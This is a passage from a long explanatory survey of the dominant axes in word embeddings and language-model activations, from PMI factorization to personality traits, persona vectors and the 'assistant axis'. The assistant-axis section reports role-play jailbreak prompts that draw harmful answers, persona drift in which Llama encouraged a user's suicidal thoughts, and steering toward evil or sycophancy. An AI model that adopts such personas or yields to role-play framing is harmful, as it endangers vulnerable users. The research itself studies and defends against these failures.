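In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends. For any two words, the best estimate is the share of their pairings that are real. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 have "doctor" as the word and 2,000 have "hospital" as the neighbor. If words fell at random, the two would meet 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times, but they actually meet 40 times. With k = 5, the program also makes about 10 fake pairs of "doctor" and "hospital". Real pairs are then 40 out of 50, so the best estimate is 80%, and the dot product that produces it is log 4, or 1.39. In general,

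w · c = log (actual meetings / meetings expected by chance) − log k

The first term on the right is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists already knew. Since log k is the same for every pair, training skip-gram means fitting short lists of numbers whose dot products reproduce a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. This is matrix factorization, as with the film ratings. Levy and Goldberg's table, built from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 rows and as many columns, or about 36 billion cells, and their embeddings had 100 to 1,000 numbers per word.

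The equation holds exactly only if the lists are long enough to reproduce every cell. In practice they are much too short, and skip-gram loses accuracy mainly on rare pairs because its training objective gives more weight to errors on frequent ones. Levy and Goldberg's result therefore doesn't show which axes the model keeps. Applying SVD to the PMI table doesn't show this either, because SVD minimizes squared error and so mainly fits the rarest pairs. Two words that never appear together have a PMI of minus infinity, and words that hardly ever do have large negative values. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that embeddings made this way completed only 8.4% of a standard set of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

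### The largest axes come first

Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's objective with an approximation that they could solve with pencil and paper. Its target is a table with the entries

M = (P − Q) / [½ (P + Q)]

where P is how often two words occur together and Q is how often they would do so by chance. For "doctor" and "hospital", M is (40 − 2) / 21, or 1.81. For words that never meet it is −2, so no cell can swamp the others. If the program weights the pairs suitably, training is an ordinary factorization of this table with squared error, and Eckart and Young's result applies. Embeddings with 200 numbers per word keep the table's 200 largest axes. The approximate model completed 65.1% of the analogies, and its main axes closely matched those of word2vec itself.

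The solution also gives the order in which the axes appear. Training starts from tiny random numbers, and each axis then grows along its own S-shaped curve. An axis of size λ in the table, with a starting variance of s², emerges after a time of about

t = (1/λ) × log(λ/s²)

If s² is 0.0001, an axis of size 10 emerges at time 1.2, one of size 5 at 2.2 and one of size 1 at 9.2. The model therefore learns the largest division among words first and adds the others one at a time, a pattern already known from deep linear networks. Stopping training early has the same effect as shortening the lists, since both leave out the smaller axes.

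In word embeddings built from two billion words of Wikipedia, the first three axes were topics. The words closest to the first were names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank", which suggest biography. "Government" and "council" were closest to the second. The third was geography, and its closest words included "adjacent", "located" and "road". War was around the eleventh axis. By the hundredth, the closest words had little in common. The topics are those of an encyclopedia, and none of the first three is a human trait.

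Gender appears less directly. Karkada and colleagues examined the steps between paired words, such as the one from "woman" to "man". A handful of the table's larger axes, rather than a single one, usually supply most of such a step, and the many small axes add mainly noise. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) note that the analogy pattern already shows in the top axes and survives even when researchers remove every word pair in the analogy from the text.

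An example with months shows why such patterns are hard to remove. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that the embeddings of the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, both in word2vec-like models and in large language models. The circle remained even after they deleted every co-occurrence between months from the table, because the months also co-occur with seasonal words. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A set of strongly seasonal words was enough to rebuild the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

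Here, the time of year is a hidden variable that affects how often thousands of words occur together. Karkada and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the size of the resulting axes grows in proportion to the number of words affected. So when many words are affected, deleting a fixed number of cells hardly changes the axes. The first axis in Congress is large for a similar reason, since whatever produces it affects most roll calls.

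Large language models predict the next word instead of the surrounding ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the argument to this task for a simplified model, in which training can freely adjust the numbers that represent each context and each word. With squared error, training factorizes a table of which words follow which contexts, and the singular values grow much as the theory predicts. A real language model has to compute its representation of each context through many layers, so the theory suggests what to expect from such models but doesn't prove that it will happen.

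### Axes built from opposites

Researchers can build an axis for a particular trait from pairs of antonyms. They subtract the embedding of "bad" from that of "good", do the same for similar pairs such as "great" and "awful", scale each difference to a length of 1 and average them. They can then score any other word by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the axis, which is the dot product of the two divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

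In an invented example where each embedding has two numbers, "good" is (3, 1) and "bad" is (−1, −2). Dividing their difference, (4, 3), by its length of 5 gives (0.8, 0.6). If "great" is (4, 4) and "awful" is (1, 0), the same steps give (0.6, 0.8). The average of the two results is (0.7, 0.7), which gives the following scores.

| Word | Embedding | Score on the good–bad axis |
|---|---|---|
| peace | (1, 7) | 0.80 |
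| chair | (5, −5) | 0 |
| thief | (−7, 1) | −0.60 |

Social scientists adopted such measurements because they reveal the associations shared by the writers of a body of text. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) recounts the main steps. In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues showed that embeddings trained on ordinary text reproduce a wide range of human biases. For example, names common among African Americans lay closer to unpleasant words than names common among white Americans did. In 2018 Garg and colleagues used embeddings to follow changes in gender and ethnic stereotypes over a century. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans added class and status in 2019. Boutyline and colleagues later tracked how the association between gender and intelligence changed in American print from 1930 to 2009 by measuring the angle between an axis for each.

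All of these axes depend on researcher-supplied word lists, which act as labels. The results therefore show that gender and class can be decoded from embeddings, but not that either is a dominant axis.

### Osgood's three dimensions

Long before word2vec, psychologists used people's ratings to look for the largest axes of word meaning. In the 1950s Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum developed the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as dirty–clean or big–small. Each word's average ratings form a row of a table with one column per scale. Factor analysis of such tables kept producing the same three factors. The largest was evaluation (good or bad), followed by potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Psychologists who study how people judge one another have found similar dimensions, including warmth and competence.

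The three factors appeared in many countries, and in ratings of things other than words. *The principals of meaning* (Hollis and Westbury, 2016) lists paintings, sculptures and even sonar signals among the cases. It also notes that when people rated political concepts, the three factors were no longer independent, because the concepts they considered good also seemed to them strong and active.

### Three components in language models

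*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) tested whether the stored embeddings of language models have the same structure. The human data came from Boutyline and Johnston's survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each of 360 words on each of 40 scales. The researchers kept 28 of the scales and the 301 words that the models store as a single unit. They dropped scales that nearly duplicated others or had too few antonyms available. They also dropped the liberal–conservative scale because its ratings varied too much to give reliable estimates.

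For each remaining scale, they built an axis from ten antonym pairs and scored all 301 words on it, mainly in three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. The scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations among the scales matched more closely. Scales that correlated in the survey, as soft and kind did, also tended to correlate in the embeddings, and the correlation between the two sets of correlations was 0.82.

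Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the table of 28 scores for each of 301 words. The first three components explained between 40 and 55% of the variance, depending on the model. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, three components would have explained about 11%.

In every size of Gemma, bad–good was the scale most closely tied to the first component. The second component was a poor match for potency. It was most closely tied to blank–colorful and bland–savory, and it ran from words like "plain" and "base" to "spicy" and "fiery", so Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy. The third, from "calm" and "slow" to "rapid" and "danger", roughly fits activity. The human ratings didn't separate activity from potency as neatly as the textbook version does. The second component of the survey was most closely tied to passive–active and slow–fast, which suggests activity,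 but its extreme words were "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other, which suggests potency.

The follow-up by Kozlowski and Boutyline used activations instead of stored embeddings. They put each of the 360 words into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations at a layer between a third and halfway through each of two Llama models. With 32 scales, the first three components of the word scores explained more than 70% of the variance. Scores for a given set of words can correlate even when the axes point in unrelated directions, so the researchers also analyzed the axes directly. In that analysis, three components explained over 45% of the variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% for unrelated axes.

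Evaluation was again the first component in both the survey and the models, and the second and third components again matched poorly. Together, however, the three components spanned nearly the same space in both. This is another example of the rotation problem, since only the good–bad axis keeps its position within that shared space. The method, canonical correlation analysis, somewhat favors agreement because it looks for the rotations that match best.

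### Side effects of moving a word

If two axes are not at right angles, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. For example, if another axis has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the beautiful–ugly axis, a word that moves 0.35 along the beautiful–ugly axis also moves 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1, along the other.

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether this affects a model's answers. They shifted a word's stored embedding along one axis by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms on a different scale it associated more with the word. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". Across all pairs of scales, this side effect increased with the cosine similarity between the two axes. For the most closely aligned pairs, it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and was smaller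 in the larger models.

The same thing happened with steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered "piano" toward "beautiful", the model's output also became more likely to describe it as soft. Steering had much weaker side effects in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one, but it also had much less effect on the intended scale, so the larger model's axes are not necessarily more independent.

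Rescaling the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction makes the axes independent, which might prevent side effects. But when Kozlowski and colleagues did this, the agreement between the models' scores and human ratings fell by about a fifth. The overlap between "kind" and "beautiful" is evidently part of what the models have learned about how people use these words. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that the overlap could also help with safety, because true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous would be easier to monitor if they all lie within a few dimensions. However, adjusting one of these is likely to move the others.

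### The largest axes of the whole embedding

Neither study shows that good–bad is a dominant axis of a language model, because researchers chose the scales and the analysis could find only directions that those scales span. Twenty of the survey's scales came from a 1958 study that had selected them to cover meaning as fully as possible, and the researchers added newer ones on social qualities, such as free–unfree. Several of the scales, including kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and sick–healthy, are partly evaluative. Like the three matching issues in the four-voter table, these overlapping scales make the first component more likely to reflect what they share. The researchers had also removed liberal–conservative, so it was unlikely to emerge as an axis.

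The scales also cover little of the available space, since the larger Llama model has 8,192 activations at each layer and 32 axes can span at most 0.4% of those dimensions. The axes might account for more than 0.4% of the variation, but checking this would require comparing them with the largest components of all the activations, computed without antonyms.

Hollis and Westbury computed the principal components of word2vec embeddings for 12,344 words, without using any labels. Google had trained the embeddings on news text, with 300 numbers per word. Hollis and Westbury then compared the components with human ratings and other facts about the words. They named a component after a measure only if each was the other's best match.

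| Component | Best match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word frequency | 0.42 |
| 2 | Concreteness | 0.64 |
| 3 | None | – |
| 4 | Specificity (word length × age at which people learn the word) | 0.43 |
| 5 | Valence (pleasant or unpleasant) | 0.50 |
| 6 | None | – |
| 7 | Dominance (in control or not) | 0.38 |

Valence, the modern name for evaluation, is the fifth component. Dominance, the counterpart of potency, is the seventh, and arousal, the counterpart of activity, has no component of its own. Good–bad is thus one of the larger axes, but it ranks behind several that have little to do with emotion. Hollis and Westbury's results fit this claim better than their stronger conclusion that the model relies primarily on emotional distinctions.

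Even the first component has more than one plausible interpretation. It correlated with concreteness (0.39) almost as strongly as with frequency. Words at one end included "implement", "evaluate" and "strengthen", and words at the other included "hussy" and "senorita", so Hollis and Westbury suggest that it may also run from active to passive or from masculine to feminine. They warn against relying on a few extreme words out of more than twelve thousand, and they had no gender ratings to test the idea.

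None of these components dominates the others as the first axis in Congress does. After giving each of the 300 original dimensions equal variance, Hollis and Westbury needed 254 components to account for 95% of the variation, compared with 280 when they shuffled the numbers at random.

*All-but-the-Top* (2017) also supports the result for frequency. It reports that the top two components of word embeddings largely encode how common a word is, and it proposes subtracting the average embedding and the leading components before using the embeddings. Koren's team removed the film and user biases for much the same reason.

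In the Wikipedia embeddings, by contrast, the largest axis corresponded to biography. The choice of words probably explains part of the difference. Karkada and colleagues used the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia, which include many surnames. Hollis and Westbury used words that people had rated for qualities such as pleasantness, and that list is unlikely to include surnames. The largest axis of an embedding therefore depends on the text and the vocabulary as well as on the method.

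### The sentiment neuron

The good–bad axis should be much larger in text written mainly to praise or complain. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a neural network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a linear probe on the network's 4,096 internal units to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, and the probe put much of its weight on a single unit.

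A simple cutoff on that one unit classified film reviews from IMDb correctly 92.3% of the time, and a probe using all 4,096 units reached 92.9%. The network also wrote enthusiastic reviews when Radford and colleagues held the unit at a high value and angry ones when they held it at a low value.

Whether a customer is pleased affects word choice throughout a review, so tracking sentiment helps a network predict the text. But the researchers used labels to find the unit, so their result shows that sentiment is decodable, not necessarily that it is dominant. It is also unusual for a single unit to carry a trait so completely. In most networks, a trait corresponds to a direction that combines many units.

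In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and similar models. They found nearly the same direction whether their method used labels or, like principal component analysis, did not. This is only limited evidence that the axis is dominant, because they used short, artificial film reviews that differed mainly in having positive or negative words. They had stronger evidence that models use the direction. When they removed it from a model's activations on sentences from real film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy in judging whether the reviewer liked the film.

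## Personality traits and characters inside language models

Most text reveals something about the character of the people in it. Novels, news reports and forum posts describe people as kind, lazy or clever and record what such people say and do, so representing character should help a model predict this text. Psychologists had studied the words people use to describe character for decades before language models existed, and researchers can compare their results with the models' axes.

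### Trait words and the Big Five

The lexical hypothesis holds that the personality differences people find most important become words in their language. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes how this idea led to the list of traits that most psychologists now use. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged English dictionary and found almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behavior from another's. Raymond Cattell reduced the 4,500 that described stable traits to 35 variables, because factor analysis of a longer list was impractical at the time. He concluded that these variables reflected 12 factors, but researchers who reanalyzed his data could not confirm this.

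In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalyzed eight sets of ratings and found only five strong, recurring factors. They correspond to extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and a fifth that psychologists have called culture, intellect or openness. Lewis Goldberg named them the "Big Five" in 1981 because each is so broad. Many of the early studies had reused Cattell's 35 variables, so Goldberg later repeated the analysis with 1,710 adjectives and found the same five factors.

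In these studies, each row of the table is a person, each column is an adjective, and each cell records how well the adjective fits the person. Factor analysis groups adjectives that tend to fit the same people. The result depends on the language and on how many factors the analyst keeps. *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (Saucier and Goldberg, 2001) compared studies in English and 12 other languages. With one factor, the analysis separates desirable from undesirable traits, much like the good–bad axis of words. With three, it usually gives broad versions of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

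The fourth and fifth factors are less consistent across languages. The Big Five are clearest in English and German, but in Italian and Hungarian, agreeableness splits into two large factors. The factor for intellect has no core that all the languages share. In 2004, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues proposed six factors based on studies in seven languages. Their model, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility and changes the boundaries between some of the other factors.

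Saucier and Goldberg treat the number of words for a trait as a sign of its importance, and they expect traits with many near-synonyms to appear as factors. That expectation follows largely from arithmetic, since thirty adjectives for friendliness enlarge an axis just as the three matching issues did in the four-voter table. The link between vocabulary size and importance is an assumption. Saucier and Goldberg add that trait words describe how people appear to behave and do not explain why.

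### Warmth and competence

Other psychologists have asked which traits observers expect to find together. Someone who hears that a new colleague is generous may also expect them to be friendly, whether or not generous people really are friendlier. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to a 1968 study by Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues. The study applied multidimensional scaling to judgments of how similar traits are and found two axes, one running from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Susan Fiske and colleagues later called these axes warmth and competence.

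Warmth and competence both run from good to bad, so an analysis that kept only one axis would probably merge them into general approval. With two axes, it can distinguish someone kind but foolish from a brilliant bully. Nearly all observers can share the same map of traits and still be wrong about people, because the map records their expectations.

### Adjectives in an early language model

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tested whether a language model would give the same factors as a survey. They began with older ratings in which 507 people described themselves and 392 described someone they knew, using 435 common adjectives. These ratings reproduced the Big Five exactly, but the five components explained only 22.4% of the variation. The first explained about 7%, so no personality axis dominates the ratings the way the first axis dominates votes in Congress.

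Cutler and Condon then put the same adjectives into DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained to fill in missing words. They placed each adjective, such as "kind", after two blanks in a sentence about how the speaker's friends see the speaker's personality. The model computes 1,024 numbers for each blank, which it uses to predict the missing word. Cutler and Condon averaged the numbers for the two blanks to get one list per adjective, so two adjectives would have similar lists if the model predicted similar words alongside them.

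The first three components resembled those in the survey, with similarity scores of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. "Amiable", "sincere" and "generous" scored highest on the first. The second separated "excitable" and "rambunctious" from "sedate" and "restrained", and the third separated "exacting" and "strict" from "lax" and "gullible". These components are close to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate components in any of the 18 models Cutler and Condon tried.

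In a multilingual model given personality adjectives in both English and Spanish, the first component separated the two languages and the second corresponded to agreeableness. A model trained to detect abusive comments produced only one clear component. The largest axis therefore reflected a trait only when neither the word list nor the model's training introduced a larger source of variation.

Later work has found more support for the Big Five. Geng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joseph Suh and colleagues that applied SVD to the probabilities language models gave to trait adjectives and found factors corresponding to all five traits.

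### Persona vectors

A model can also write as if it had a trait, and researchers can record its activations while it does so. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for turning such recordings into a direction, called a persona vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researcher writes one instruction that calls for the trait and another that calls for its opposite, then has the model answer the same questions under each. For instance, a model told to be evil might advise someone who finds a neighbor's lost wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

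A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the researcher keeps only clear cases. The persona vector is then

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations with its opposite)

The researcher can then use v to steer the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the steering strength as a fraction of the activations' usual length, so that a given setting has the same relative strength in models whose activations differ in size.

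Researchers choose the trait for a persona vector before the analysis begins, so a vector that works does not show that the trait is a dominant axis. To find dominant axes, they must get vectors for many traits and analyze how they vary.

### 385 traits and two large components

Geng and colleagues did this using an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly–brave. About 3.4 million people had given 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales. The researchers removed scales with few clear cases at either end. They also removed scales for age, gender, looks, occupation, religion and political party, so these traits had little chance of emerging as axes. The model gave usable results for 385 of the remaining 414 scales.

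The researchers used the average ratings of 2,000 characters to calculate the correlation between every pair of scales. If characters rated as brave also tend to be rated as loyal, the two scales have a high correlation. The table of correlations is very reliable. When the researchers randomly split the quiz sessions into two halves, the tables from the two halves correlated at 0.998.

The researchers used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. For each end of a scale, they told it to play each of the five characters with the most extreme ratings and named the trait, as in "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". For each character, the model generated three answers about what it would do in each of ten situations chosen to bring out the trait, giving up to 150 answers for each end. A second model discarded answers that did not show the trait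 clearly. The researchers then subtracted the average activations at one end from those at the other to get a vector of 3,584 numbers for each scale.

The researchers then computed the correlation between every two vectors and compared these correlations with the human ones. Across the 73,920 pairs of scales, the two sets correlated at 0.77. The figure was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs from groups of scales that people treat as almost interchangeable, so near-synonyms explain only a little of the agreement. Agreement was highest for scales such as empath–psychopath and lowest for those that apply to few characters or have no clear meaning, such as activist–nonpartisan and Coke–Pepsi.

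#### Whether the names did the work

Geng and colleagues picked the characters by their human ratings, so some of the agreement could come from the method. If the same villains are rated highest for both "cruel" and "cunning", the model plays the same villains for both traits, and the two vectors will be similar even if the model does not associate the words. To check this, the researchers compared three kinds of prompt on the 220 traits for which all three worked.

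| Prompt | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Character's name and trait | 0.775 |
| Character's name only | 0.707 |
| Trait only | 0.635 |

Names without trait words gave better agreement than trait words without names, which suggests that the choice of characters matters. But part of the drop from 0.775 to 0.635 may come from Qwen's safety training, which makes it less likely to act badly when it has no character to play. With trait words alone, it failed to produce enough clear answers for the harmful end of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales. The remaining scales may also have noisier vectors. The lower figure is the better estimate of what the model contributes independently of the ratings, and it is still far above chance: none of 10,000 random rearrangements came close to it.

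#### Competence first, warmth second

Principal component analysis of the 385 vectors gave two large components, which explained 37% and 22% of the variance. The third explained less than 10%. The first component separated knowledgeable from ignorant, precise from vague, deep from shallow, and diligent from lazy, which is close to intellectual competence. The second separated warm from cold, kind from cruel, and joyful from miserable. The analysis used no prior grouping of the traits, so these are dominant axes of the vectors themselves, and they match the two that Rosenberg found in 1968.

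The order of the two components is less certain than the pair itself. In DeBERTa, the component closest to warmth came first. The difference may arise because Geng and colleagues averaged activations over whole answers. Activations also encode vocabulary and style, and a learned character uses longer words and more exact sentences than an ignorant one. Scales such as small vocabulary–big vocabulary and factual–exaggerating scored high on the first component, so some of its size may come from how the answers were worded. The analysis also used the vectors made with characters' names, so it has the same weakness as the 0.775 figure.

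The vectors also apply to text that the model did not write. Geng and colleagues collected quotations from 256 characters not used to make the vectors, ran each character's lines through Qwen, and measured how far the activations pointed along each trait vector. The median correlation between the resulting profiles and audiences' ratings was 0.33 over all 385 traits and 0.40 over the 195 that had agreed best. For 7% of characters, the correlation on those 195 traits was negative. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, so his lines appear cold and selfish, although audiences consider him warm. The vectors evidently measure how a character talks, which can differ from what the character is like.

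The study covers only one model, Qwen. The researchers did not steer it with these vectors, so the study does not show that Qwen relies on the two components when generating text.

### Hundreds of roles and the assistant

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is a model trained to predict text from many sources. This first stage is called pretraining. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where this assistant sits among the other characters a model can play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open models that had gone through both stages.

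Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles with the help of another model, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether each answer fully played the role, partly played it while still admitting to being an AI, or did not play it. The researchers averaged the activations for each role's full and partial answers separately to get role vectors. They then subtracted the overall average from these vectors and computed the principal components.

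They repeated the analysis with 240 traits. Each trait vector was the difference between answers that showed the trait and answers that avoided it, as in Chen's method. The table gives the first three components of the role and trait spaces, and the correlation between models in the roles' or traits' positions along each component.

| Component | Roles | Agreement between models | Traits | Agreement between models |
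|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fanciful characters (bard, ghost) to assistant-like ones (reviewer, consultant) | Above 0.92 | Conscientious to impulsive | Above 0.81 |
| 2 | Collective (hive, swarm) to individual (teenager, amateur) in Qwen and Llama; informal to systematic in Gemma | 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma | Analytical to intuitive in Qwen and Llama; understated to expansive in Gemma | Above 0.70 |
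| 3 | Different in each model | 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, near 0 with Gemma | Accessible to erudite in Qwen and Llama; flexible to imposing in Gemma | Above 0.72 |

The first role component is very similar in models from three companies. The first trait component is nearly as consistent, although in Llama it runs more from agreeable to antagonistic. In all three models, one end of the trait component has traits that developers want in an assistant ("methodical", "calm", "diplomatic"), and the other end has traits they discourage ("flippant", "bitter", "mercurial").

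These trait components differ from the warmth and competence that Geng and colleagues found. The third comes closest, but in Qwen it runs from "empathetic" and "forgiving" to "erudite" and "specialized", so warmth and learning are opposite ends of one axis instead of separate axes. The two studies used different traits, prompts and models, and either could have found a different first component with a different list of traits. It is safer to conclude that a few broad components organize traits in all these models than that any particular one must come first.

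The number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance also differs between models. For role vectors, Lu and colleagues needed 4 in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, and for trait vectors they needed 4, 4 and 7. When they measured activations during 18,777 ordinary chat replies, the role components explained only 19 to 34% of the variance. The rest presumably reflects what the replies were about and how they were worded. Even the first role component is therefore dominant only among differences between characters.

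One design choice probably enlarged the first component. The full and partial answers for a role became separate vectors, so at least 100 roles in each model appear twice, once as the role itself and once as an AI imitating it. The two versions differ in exactly what the first component measures. These pairs cannot be the whole explanation, because assistant-like traits also fell at one end of the first component in the trait analysis, which used no such pairs.

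### What moving along the axis does

Lu and colleagues also recorded each model's activations when it answered as itself, the default assistant. On the first role component, the default assistant was within 3% of one end of the full range. On the next nine, it was somewhere in the middle. They then defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average for all fully played roles. Its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model. Finding the first component doesn't require labeling which answers come from the assistant, as defining the assistant axis does, so their agreement is evidence that similarity to the assistant is a dominant axis of role space.

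Steering the models away from the assistant character made them more likely to adopt other identities. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, but after moderate steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Gemma and Llama produce mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering toward the assistant made the models harder to misuse. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful request with an instruction to play someone who would agree to it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89% of these prompts, but to at most 4.5% of the same kinds of request without a role. Steering significantly reduced the harmful answers, and the models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

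A gentler method, activation capping, changes activations only when they fall below a chosen minimum on the axis. If the minimum is 5, the program moves an activation at 3 up to 5 and leaves one at 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

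Models also move along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. The model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell.

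A model is less likely to cause harm near the assistant end of the axis, but the axis does not measure goodness. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet Qwen gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. Across many roles, position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers, at 0.39 to 0.52.

### Talk about character and differences among people

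These components may not be the main ways in which people differ, because the rows of the tables are not people. In a personality survey, "generous" and "kind" correlate if the same individuals get high ratings for both, whereas in DeBERTa they correlate if they fit the same sentences, and would do so even if everyone were equally generous. Geng's human ratings do vary from one character to another, but the characters are fictional, and their authors may combine traits in the ways audiences expect.

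Surveys have a milder form of the same problem. In the 1970s Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that when people rate others, they rely much more on their ideas of which traits go together than on what those others are actually like. Cutler and Condon agree that word meanings account for most of the shared pattern in survey ratings, but they say the lexical hypothesis predicts this, and they attribute much of the remaining variation to real differences in personality. Agreement between a survey and a language model can't settle the dispute, because the people who fill in surveys speak the same language that the model learned from.

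Openness is better evidence that the two kinds of structure can differ. It was the personality trait that Facebook Likes predicted best, so people visibly differ in it. Yet it had no component of its own in DeBERTa or the other models that Cutler and Condon tested. Cutler and Condon accept that openness and neuroticism are well-established traits. A trait can evidently influence what many people do without having a large, tightly connected vocabulary. Finding the axes along which people differ requires a table with a row for each person, such as one made from individuals' own writing.

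### Whether post-training created the assistant axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the assistant end of the axis exists only because developers added it by training the model to be an assistant. They ran the finished model's answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not had that training, and recomputed the components. The first three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the finished model, and the default assistant was again at one end of the first.

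The striking similarity shows that a base model represents the differences between these answers in nearly the same way as the finished model. But both models processed the same text, and the finished model had written all of it, including every remark about being an AI. The test therefore doesn't show whether the characters in a base model's own writing would vary mainly along this axis.

A second test used base models' own writing. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the assistant axis from the post-trained versions as the base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant produced more descriptions of therapists and consultants, fewer of people with a religious or spiritual purpose, and more traits such as "friendly" and "helpful". The direction was therefore already associated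 with helpful human professionals before post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that associations such as being an AI came later, though some of these could also have come from pretraining, since web text by then included chatbots' replies.

These tests suggest that most of the axis forms during pretraining and that post-training makes one end of it the model's default. They do not show how large the axis would be among characters that a base model generates on its own.

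Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide better evidence on when individual traits appear, because their vectors come from text that the base model wrote. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who was evil in some stories and harmless in others, and had the model continue the story. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed earlier.

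These early vectors still steered the finished chatbot, though their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. For comparison, random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0. The four traits developed at different times. The vector for evil soon reached its full effect, while the one for humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The researchers did not test the assistant axis, and results for four traits they chose cannot establish which axes are largest.

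Post-training left these directions in place but changed how strongly the model responded to them. The earlier stage, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, weakened only steering toward rudeness. Steering toward evil or sycophancy became less effective mainly after the later stage, in which developers train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

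## Political position inside language models

Kozlowski's first study of word meanings left out the liberal–conservative scale, and Geng's study of fictional characters left out political party, so neither could show whether language models arrange people by politics. Other researchers have tested this directly, often by training linear probes to predict DW-NOMINATE scores, which run from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

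### 552 lawmakers and 1,024 probes

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on three small open chat models: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna (a variant of Llama 2). They wrote one prompt for each of 552 politicians who served during the 116th Congress (2019–21), including the president and people who took over seats during the term. The prompts were identical except for the politician's name. Each asked for a statement by that politician and supplied the first words of the answer, such as "In 2019, Susan Collins said that".

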